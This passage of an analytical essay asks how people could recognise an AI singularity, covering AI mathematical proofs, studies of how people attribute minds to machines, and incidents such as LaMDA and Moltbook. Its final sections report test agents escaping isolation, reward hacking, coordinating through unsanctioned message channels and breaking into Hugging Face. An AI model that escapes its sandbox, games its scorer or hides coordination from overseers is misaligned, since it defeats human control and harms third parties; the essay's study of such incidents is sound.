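A list of varied tasks is harder to saturate than a single test. Marcus and Brundage drew up such a list for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. An AI must understand a new film and a new novel well enough to discuss the characters' motives, and write biographies without invented facts and legal briefs without invented cases. It must also master a new video game within hours, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The remaining tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and to make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help.

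Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task. For the proof task, the most relevant evidence is Anthropic's report that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer could check. This is impressive, but it is one very difficult proof, and the task requires the ability to convert any proof. The literary tasks need human judges, whose standards could shift as AI writing becomes familiar.

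Passing all ten tasks would be good evidence of AGI, because the tasks have so little in common. It would not show that a singularity had begun, because none of the tasks is to build a better AI and none measures how fast AI is improving. An AI that passed all ten in 2027 might be the result of a decade of ordinary investment, and its successor might be only slightly better. The scientific discovery task comes closest to Good's mechanism, since a discovery could be about AI itself.

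### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Unsolved problems have no maximum score, so discoveries can reveal progress after tests have saturated. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI turned to unsolved problems partly because its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated.

An unsolved problem has no answer key, and a claimed solution may be wrong or already published. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published solutions that the owner of a website about the problems did not know of.

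A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Computers have checked some of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026), an outsider, describes downloading all the Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

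Human checking has been slower. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but the overall error rate is unknown because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts by then. Press accounts differ on the role of the independent panel that advised OpenAI on the release. Engadget said the panel had confirmed the breakthroughs, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it had not endorsed the findings.

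The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, is zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker "quasi-Riemann" result, that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists have since studied the proof closely and found that it needed no new concepts, only unexpected connections between old ones. One of them, Maksym Radziwiłł, called the implications "staggering".

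How the model found its results is less certain than whether they are right. OpenAI told journalists that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he would treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to repeat the results. The Free Press Journal reports that the zeta-function work did not follow the usual procedure and that people edited the write-up. A proof checker can confirm a theorem but can't show how much help the AI had, which matters more for recognising a singularity.

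### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

Lean relies on a small program, the *kernel*, to check each step of a proof against basic logical axioms. A pass could still mislead people if the code proved a different statement, relied on an extra assumption or exploited a bug. In September, the security company Trail of Bits had published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code, so a pass from that version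 alone would not have been enough to confirm the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written checkers, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the complete proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which might seem circular, but anyone can repeat them using the files and instructions he published. Con-leche takes less than four minutes on a large computer.

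The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled it by then. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Con-leche and another checker come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The proof could now be wrong only if several independent programs shared an unnoticed fault, which is very unlikely.

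Official recognition will take longer because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, at least two further years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

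### A checked proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, as far as software can establish it, but not why. Experts quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* could not make sense of the outline in Alpöge's note, and one said that only the Lean code gave any reason to take it seriously. The mathematician Brian Conrad, quoted in *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof that he didn't fully understand himself.

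This opacity should not be taken as a sign of superintelligence, because much of the length comes from spelling out every step for a computer. Specialists understand Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 129 pages, yet Claude's Lean version came to 13 million lines. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has already cut the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines. That claim needs confirmation, but it would mean that more than 99% of the code was unnecessary.

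Mathematicians may come to understand the Riemann proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Number theorists recognised the ingredients of the quasi-Riemann proof once they had worked through it, and they could do the same with this one.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and gain insight from, so Alpöge's code does not count as one. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it makes little difference to what the result shows about AI, because the system reached a correct answer that people had failed to find for more than 160 years.

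### What the discoveries reveal about self-improvement

The Riemann proof meets one requirement for a good sign of a singularity, because people chose it beforehand. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky calling it the mathematical result most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. In August, Anthropic said it did not expect the methods Claude was using on the problem to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

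Yudkowsky argues for alarm because the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. This is plausible for the parts of AI research that a computer can score, but less so for choosing research directions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that these abilities don't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

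Claude also had expert help. Alpöge says he combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and chose the right place to apply them. He says Claude then went beyond his own command of the mathematics. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how the work was divided. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released an incomplete proof of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for nearly 12 years without AI, and which he says still has problems. If he can fix them, a determined human could also prove the hypothesis, and the AI's advantage was speed more than a wholly different kind of mind.

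A proof was more likely if a singularity had begun, but it could also have come from heavy investment in the kind of mathematics that computers can check. If a proof was four times as likely with a singularity as without one, someone who had put the probability of a singularity at 5% should raise it to about 17%. That is a substantial change from one event, but it is still much more probable that no singularity had begun.

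The number of discoveries is a poor guide to acceleration. OpenAI announced one major result in May, ten on 1 August, hundreds on 6 October and three on 26 October. These counts depend on how many problems the company tried, how much computing power it used and when it chose to publish, so neither the rise to hundreds nor the fall to three shows a matching change in its AI's ability. The effort behind each result also varies greatly. For the Navier–Stokes problem, ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, whereas the average October result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

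Test scores and discoveries show how capable AI is in the fields people have tested, and in mathematics it is now extremely capable. They don't show whether AI is speeding up the development of its successors. One laboratory could build a model capable of proving the Riemann hypothesis by buying more chips and hiring more people, while another could reach the same level because its previous model had done most of the research. The two models would produce the same scores and proofs, but Good's mechanism would be operating only in the second laboratory. A company could provide more direct evidence by giving the model a problem in AI training, then reporting how much the solution sped up the development of the next model and how much human work and computing power the solution required.

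## Experiments on how people judge machines they cannot see into

Outsiders who see only a model's scores and proofs have to guess what produced them. According to the false-alarm argument, they may conclude too much from being unable to explain the machine. Psychologists have tested several parts of that inference and found that people readily attribute minds to machines and overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. There is much less evidence that being unable to see inside a machine makes people overrate what it can do.

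### Clever Hans

The classic case of false attribution is Hans, a horse exhibited by Wilhelm von Osten in the early twentieth century. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and seemed able to read, do sums and recognise musical notes. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* recounts that a commission of 13 experts found no trickery. They were right that von Osten wasn't cheating, but they had not explained how Hans produced his answers.

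In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes comparing Hans's answers when the questioner knew the solution with those given when the questioner did not.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

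For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he could not. (Horse Journals mistakenly attributes these figures to the test of what the questioner knew.) Hans was responding to tiny movements that people made without realising it. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when he reached the right number.

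Von Osten had run experiments too, and they had misled him. He believed that Hans could hear questions that people only thought. Hans got 95% of the answers wrong in 20 trials in which von Osten blocked the supposed sound, and every answer right in 28 trials in which he let it through. Pfungst could not reproduce this, and found that Hans did just as well when nobody asked a question, even silently. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Von Osten knew which outcome his theory predicted, and presumably conveyed it to the horse through his posture.

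Weak blinding can be almost as misleading as none. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he clearly couldn't see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 in which nobody could be sure whether he could. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, which made Hans appear to be right about 53% of the time without any visual cue.

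Pfungst studied the horse, not the spectators, so his results don't show how many people overrated Hans or whether they did so because they couldn't explain him. His method is still a good template for testing AI, because it removes every way for the questioner to supply the answer. Using an unsolved problem such as the Riemann hypothesis achieves part of this, since the questioner has no proof to pass on. But a mathematician can still steer a model towards a promising approach. To rule that out, the prompts would have to come from someone who doesn't know which approaches are promising.

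### Unpredictable machines and minds

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) studied how people judge machines that behave unexpectedly. They first asked two groups of 49 and 63 students about their own computers. Students whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own, or its own beliefs and desires (correlations of 0.52 and 0.34). These correlations could have had other causes, such as how long people had owned their computers, so the next study was an experiment.

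In one experiment, 32 people read about 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that ran away or jumped on its owner when the snooze button was pressed. Some participants read that the owner could program which it did, while others read that it might do either. People rated the gadgets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as intentions, consciousness and emotions, giving the unpredictable ones an average of 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. But they rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient, at 3.34 compared with 4.11.

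Another experiment used a computer program presented as the operating system of a robot called Asimo. Fifty-five visitors to a Chicago museum each asked it ten yes-or-no questions. It answered at random, giving some visitors five of each answer and others eight of one and two of the other. On a five-point scale, visitors who got the even mixture credited Asimo with more mind (1.87) than those who got mostly "yes" (1.57) or mostly "no" (1.26), though only the difference from the "no" group was statistically significant on its own. The groups' ratings of Asimo's efficiency did not differ significantly.

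These findings support only part of the false-alarm argument. Unpredictability made people slightly more willing to attribute a mind to a machine, but it did not make them think the machine was better at its job. The ratings of mind also stayed near the bottom of the scale. Waytz and colleagues varied how predictable the machines were, not how much people knew about their inner workings, which were hidden in both conditions. An AI system can be opaque but quite predictable, like a network that sorts photographs correctly nearly every time.

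People may attribute more mind to a machine when they badly want to know what it will do next. In a further experiment, 63 people watched videos of a robot, and some of them earned a dollar each time they correctly predicted its next action. Those making predictions rated the robot's mind at 2.20 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.65 among those who only watched. The same effect might occur in investors and forecasters who follow AI closely, though their situation is very different from predicting a household robot's actions for a few dollars.

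The last study suggests how people might make the opposite error. Forty-two people watched videos of a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. When Waytz and colleagues told them to think of these things as having human qualities, they felt they understood and could predict them better than when they had to describe them objectively. The researchers did not check whether the predictions were accurate. If the same happens with chatbots, talking to one as if it were a person could make it seem less mysterious than it is, and people might then miss a change that ought to puzzle them.

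### Overestimated understanding

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people know the limits of their own understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

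People claimed to understand more before they tried to explain than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) notes that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one likely reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could easily mistake their knowledge of how to operate it for knowledge of how it works.

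In three preregistered studies, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people who had tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, they were less sure that they knew how snow forms. The usual explanation of the illusion, that writing about a mechanism exposes the gaps in what a person knows about it, does not account for this. The exercise may therefore make people more modest in general, without showing them which of their beliefs are weak.

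These experiments measure people's confidence in their own understanding, not their opinion of machines. The illusion could contribute to either mistake about a singularity, by making one person too sure that AI is improving itself and another too sure that it is only predicting text. Asking both to write down how one model produces a better successor, and which steps people still do, would probably lower their confidence. It would also give others specific claims to check, which is useful even if Meyers et al. are right about why confidence falls. An expert can supply the correct explanation of a zipper, but nobody can yet do that for a large language model, so there is no way to measure how far a person's account of one falls short.

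*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that the illusion of understanding will grow as people get more of their answers from AI, because they may feel that they know whatever they can easily look up. This is a plausible prediction, but not an experimental result.

### Taking a machine for a person

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. The participants took turns as the judge and as the human the judge had to identify. Each conversation lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

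| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without one | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without one | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, rarely writes more than a few words and doesn't know much about the world. It doubled GPT-4.5's success without making the model more capable. If anything, it helped by making the model display less knowledge.

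If the judges in the GPT-4.5 persona games had been unable to tell the model from a person, they would have picked it as the human about 50% of the time, not 73%. Reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. The judges were therefore responding to some real difference between the model and the people, but they misinterpreted it.

Some judges took ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, for a human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. This mistake comes from what people expect machines to be like, rather than from being impressed by one, so it may change as AI does.

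The opposite mistake, taking people for machines, is common too. *Who are you?* (2026) mentions an earlier version of the test in which judges talked to only one partner at a time and recognised real people as human only 66% of the time. In a larger version with two-minute chats, more than 1.5 million players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% when the partner was a bot.

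Later work has tried to make the test harder for the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) expected judges in Finland to do better than chance, because a model would struggle with the Finnish language and culture. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With the undecided games left out, this small sample is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 67%, so it does not rule out a fairly useful ability to spot the machine.

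Jones and Bergen say the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than directly measuring intelligence. Their judges seem to have treated it that way, since they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Judges also tended to be right when they decided a partner was human because it *didn't* know something, which resembles the AI effect. A superintelligent machine that did not try to hide its knowledge might fail the test, so failing is no evidence that a machine is unimpressive.

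### Whether expertise helps

Jones and Bergen found no consistent relationship between judges' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models, or how often they used chatbots. This leaves open whether experts judge better, because the participants rated their own knowledge and the study did not set out to recruit specialists. Rozenblit and Keil's illusion also affects experts, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*.

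The judges' tactics predicted their accuracy better than their backgrounds did. Judges did best when they said something bizarre to see how the other side would react, or tried a known trick for making a chatbot drop its instructions. Small talk was much more popular, but asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective tactics. Judges chose their own tactics, so the better judges may simply have chosen better ones. Researchers could test this by teaching the tactics to a random half of the judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of the conversations into a standard test for automated judges, but these judges work from transcripts and can't ask their own questions.

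Thirteen experts watched Hans without finding the cue he was responding to. Pfungst found it by controlling what the questioner knew and what the horse could see.

### An experiment on recognising a singularity

None of these studies asked anyone to recognise a singularity. A closer test could use records from simulated AI laboratories. Researchers would generate the records from the growth law, with feedback strong enough to sustain acceleration in half of them and slightly too weak in the rest. Participants would see each record a few simulated months at a time, with samples of the model's work, and say whether the acceleration would sustain itself. As in Pfungst's tests, the person running each session would not know the answer.

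To isolate the effect of opacity, a random half of the participants would read an accurate account of how the simulated model works, and the rest would read an unrelated text of the same length. Both groups would then explain what they had read, because explaining any subject might lower confidence. To look for a bias against AI, the experiment could also tell some participants that a person had produced the work samples and ask everyone to rate them.

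Let *H* be the share of self-sustaining records that participants correctly flag, and *F* the share of the other records that they flag by mistake. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two cases apart from the readiness to say "yes" with two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a negative *c* means a tendency to raise the alarm. The figures below are invented to show what the experiment could distinguish.

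| Possible result | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who read the explanation | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Opacity makes people readier to raise the alarm | 84% | 48% | 1.04 | −0.47 |
| Opacity makes people worse at telling the cases apart | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

If the false-alarm argument is right, we should expect something like the second row. In the third row, opacity leads people to miss singularities as well as raise false alarms, and the remedy would be better information instead of more caution.

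An alarm is also weaker evidence of a self-sustaining record when such records are rare, so the experiment would need to vary their proportion and tell participants what it was.

Even a well-run version would have to take its "true" cases from a growth model, because nobody has records of a real singularity. People who learned to recognise those cases might still fail to recognise a real one if it followed a different path.

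## Incidents taken as signs of a singularity

Nobody has run that experiment, so the closest evidence comes from incidents in which machines surprised people. In three of them, between 2022 and 2026, somebody concluded that an AI had a mind or that a singularity had begun. The American stock-market crash of May 2010 is a useful comparison because it was just as baffling at first, but investigators eventually explained most of it without appealing to a superior intelligence.

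### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. About one in seven securities fell by more than 10%, and some traded for a penny. Possible explanations included a trader's typing error, computer hacking and terrorism.

Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published 12 days after the crash, reported that staff had found no evidence for any of these explanations and still had only working hypotheses. Programs were trading within microseconds, but the records of what they did had no standard format and had to be collected partly by hand.

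The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explained the crash almost five months later. An investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but their holdings grew by only about 200. Their trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster even as the price was falling. The price of the contracts fell by about 3% in four minutes.

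The programs did not need superior intelligence to do this. The selling program followed a rule anyone could understand, but its interaction with other programs caused a collapse that nobody had planned. Humphreys describes this kind of opacity in simulations of many interacting agents.

Parts of the explanation remained in dispute. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the futures traded, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). In 2015 the CFTC charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with market manipulation that had contributed to the conditions for the crash. The following year he admitted helping to cause an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K.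 Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). A complete explanation can therefore take years even when every program involved is simple.

An important clue was available the same day, when an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. and the price then rebounded. We would expect this if fast programs were reacting to one another, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The preliminary report also described a large seller that kept selling throughout the price drop. A single time-stamped record of orders across all the markets would have helped investigators connect these clues much sooner.

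### LaMDA

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. He released conversations in which LaMDA called itself a person and said it feared being switched off. Google said its staff had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support the claim. The company dismissed him in July.

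A machine could be sentient without being able to improve AI, so sentience would not amount to a singularity. No accepted test could settle whether LaMDA was sentient, but anyone with access to it could check how strong the evidence from its conversations was. Lemoine had suggested to LaMDA that it would like more people to know it was sentient, and LaMDA agreed. When Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said it had behaved like a robot because she had treated it like one. If he was right, his own treatment of LaMDA may also explain why it had told him it was a person.

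Asking the same question with the opposite assumption would have revealed this within minutes. Pfungst took the same precaution with Hans, whose questioners also supplied the answers without realising it.

According to Live Science, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have another explanation for such claims. They argue that the idea of conscious machines is a tactic for promoting AI products. That may explain some claims, but it fits this one badly because the company selling the products rejected the claim.

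### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could watch but were not supposed to post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, and one complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", as Axios reported in *No humans needed* (2026).

On 30 January, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". "Takeoff" means a rapid rise in AI capability, and by writing "adjacent" Karpathy stopped short of claiming that one had begun. Elon Musk went further the next day, replying to Karpathy, "Just the very early stages of the singularity", and adding that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Fortune (2026)). Musk's point about energy is true, but he did not mention AI improving itself in either remark.

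The site was poor evidence of what agents do on their own. The security company Wiz found that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. People could also pose as agents and post, and the site had no way to check whether a poster was an agent (Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*). Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that the screenshots Karpathy quoted were fake. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he later called the site a "dumpster fire".

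Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people had been involved. Most agents on the site ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting might mean that a person had intervened. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

and treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% fell into the first group and 54.8% into the second, with the rest in between. Li also traced six of the site's most famous phenomena, including the religion and the claims of consciousness. Four probably began with human involvement, one followed from the site's own design, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

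These percentages are less certain than they look. An agent that posted every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 44-hour gap, would score just over 1, and the whole site was offline for about 44 hours during the period. Li treats the shutdown as a check on the method, because accounts with irregular timing were the first to return. But every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return shows only that the owner was paying attention. Li also found no link between irregular timing and promotional wording or other signs of human direction in the posts. He concludes that timing and content capture different kinds of influence, but timing may instead be a poor measure of influence.

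Some of the agents' social behaviour was probably real. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's norms. Hostile posts led to more hostility within a discussion, but agents usually withdrew instead of escalating a quarrel. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the agents' society developed very differently from human societies. Both findings are about accounts, though, and it is not known who was behind them.

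The most useful early check was to ask who controlled the accounts. Wiz found the exposed database within minutes and first contacted the site on the day of Musk's post. Its figures were public by 2 February, and Li's paper followed ten days later. Outsiders got an answer so quickly because a security fault exposed the site's records, and they can't count on such a fault in other cases.

The posts would have been weak evidence of a singularity even if agents had written all of them unaided. Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of religion and science fiction. Platformer also notes that Claude, the model behind many of the agents, tends to start discussing consciousness when it talks to copies of itself. Agents producing a measurably better AI model would have been a more relevant sign, but nobody reported that.

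### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. The next day, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about the break-in and other recent advances (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Three days later, Altman also declared that the singularity had arrived.

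According to early reports, the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. It was still very persistent. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days.

Several experts saw nothing like a singularity in this. Crowcroft blamed poor isolation, and told Live Science that he and colleagues had built a system that let Britain's National Health Service work safely on confidential data behind two firewalls. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the incident reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. According to Shivam, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the model had never departed from the goal it was given. Riemer and Peter, writing for the University of Sydney,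 blamed a "gross failure of security governance". They thought that talk of agents "going rogue" excused OpenAI's engineering, and that people took the incident for an awakening because the models' language sounds human.

James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, instead agreed with Altman and cited the break-in as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control".

### What METR's investigation found

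All of these people gave their views before outsiders had seen the agents' records. On 26 August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research learned from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

Some of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another, which nobody at OpenAI had planned for. About 1,200 agents eventually used this channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

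The agents also divided up the work. One acted as coordinator and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents developed conventions for claiming tasks and vetoing plans, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. METR found that together they achieved things they could not have achieved alone.

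The agents' main purpose was to get a passing score. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the required answer for any task, but they didn't rely on it, because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up that check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, which doesn't suggest intelligence far beyond the human level.

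OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, although METR says the report discloses any omission that was important to its conclusions. METR had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its account of motives relies largely on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may not fully record what drove them. The evidence for the scale of the coordination is stronger, because it comes directly from the agents' messages.

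### How the two readings fared

METR's findings support much of what the sceptics said. No agent designed a better model, so the incident was not an example of Good's mechanism. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also fits Crowcroft's diagnosis, since it found that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the attack.

But poor isolation explains how the agents got out, not why they organised themselves. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued the wrong aims, as of security (CyberScoop's *OpenAI*). Live Science reports that Anthropic also disclosed similar break-ins by Claude on 30 July, and The Decoder says that METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across all major AI companies. Bad security throughout the industry would not explain why so many agents tried to escape.

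Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the overall goal, but OpenAI gave each agent its own task, and an agent that risked failing that task to help others was no longer simply maximising its own score. The agents had in effect adopted a shared aim that nobody had assigned them, though it grew out of the aim they were given.

Riemer and Peter's point about fixed weights also matters less than it seemed. No model changed, but the agents learned as a group, because they stored what they found where later agents could read it. The group had accumulated far more information by 11 July than by 8 July, and an agent that joined late could use it immediately. This falls well short of recursive self-improvement, because the underlying models became no more capable.

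Barrat was right in a limited sense, since OpenAI did lose control of these agents for several days. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI didn't know the agents had attacked Hugging Face until it asked the company to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. But losing control of one group of agents is different from losing control of AI. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that OpenAI had still been able to shut the agents down.

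The incident can therefore be new and alarming without being a singularity. One of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In January, agents on Moltbook had appeared to form a self-organising society, though people probably produced much of that activity. Six months later, hundreds of agents did organise themselves, without anyone watching.

OpenAI could have found out sooner. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour first emerged in May, more than two months before the attack, and Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An automatic alert for messages between supposedly isolated agents would have exposed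 the coordination before the attack on Hugging Face.

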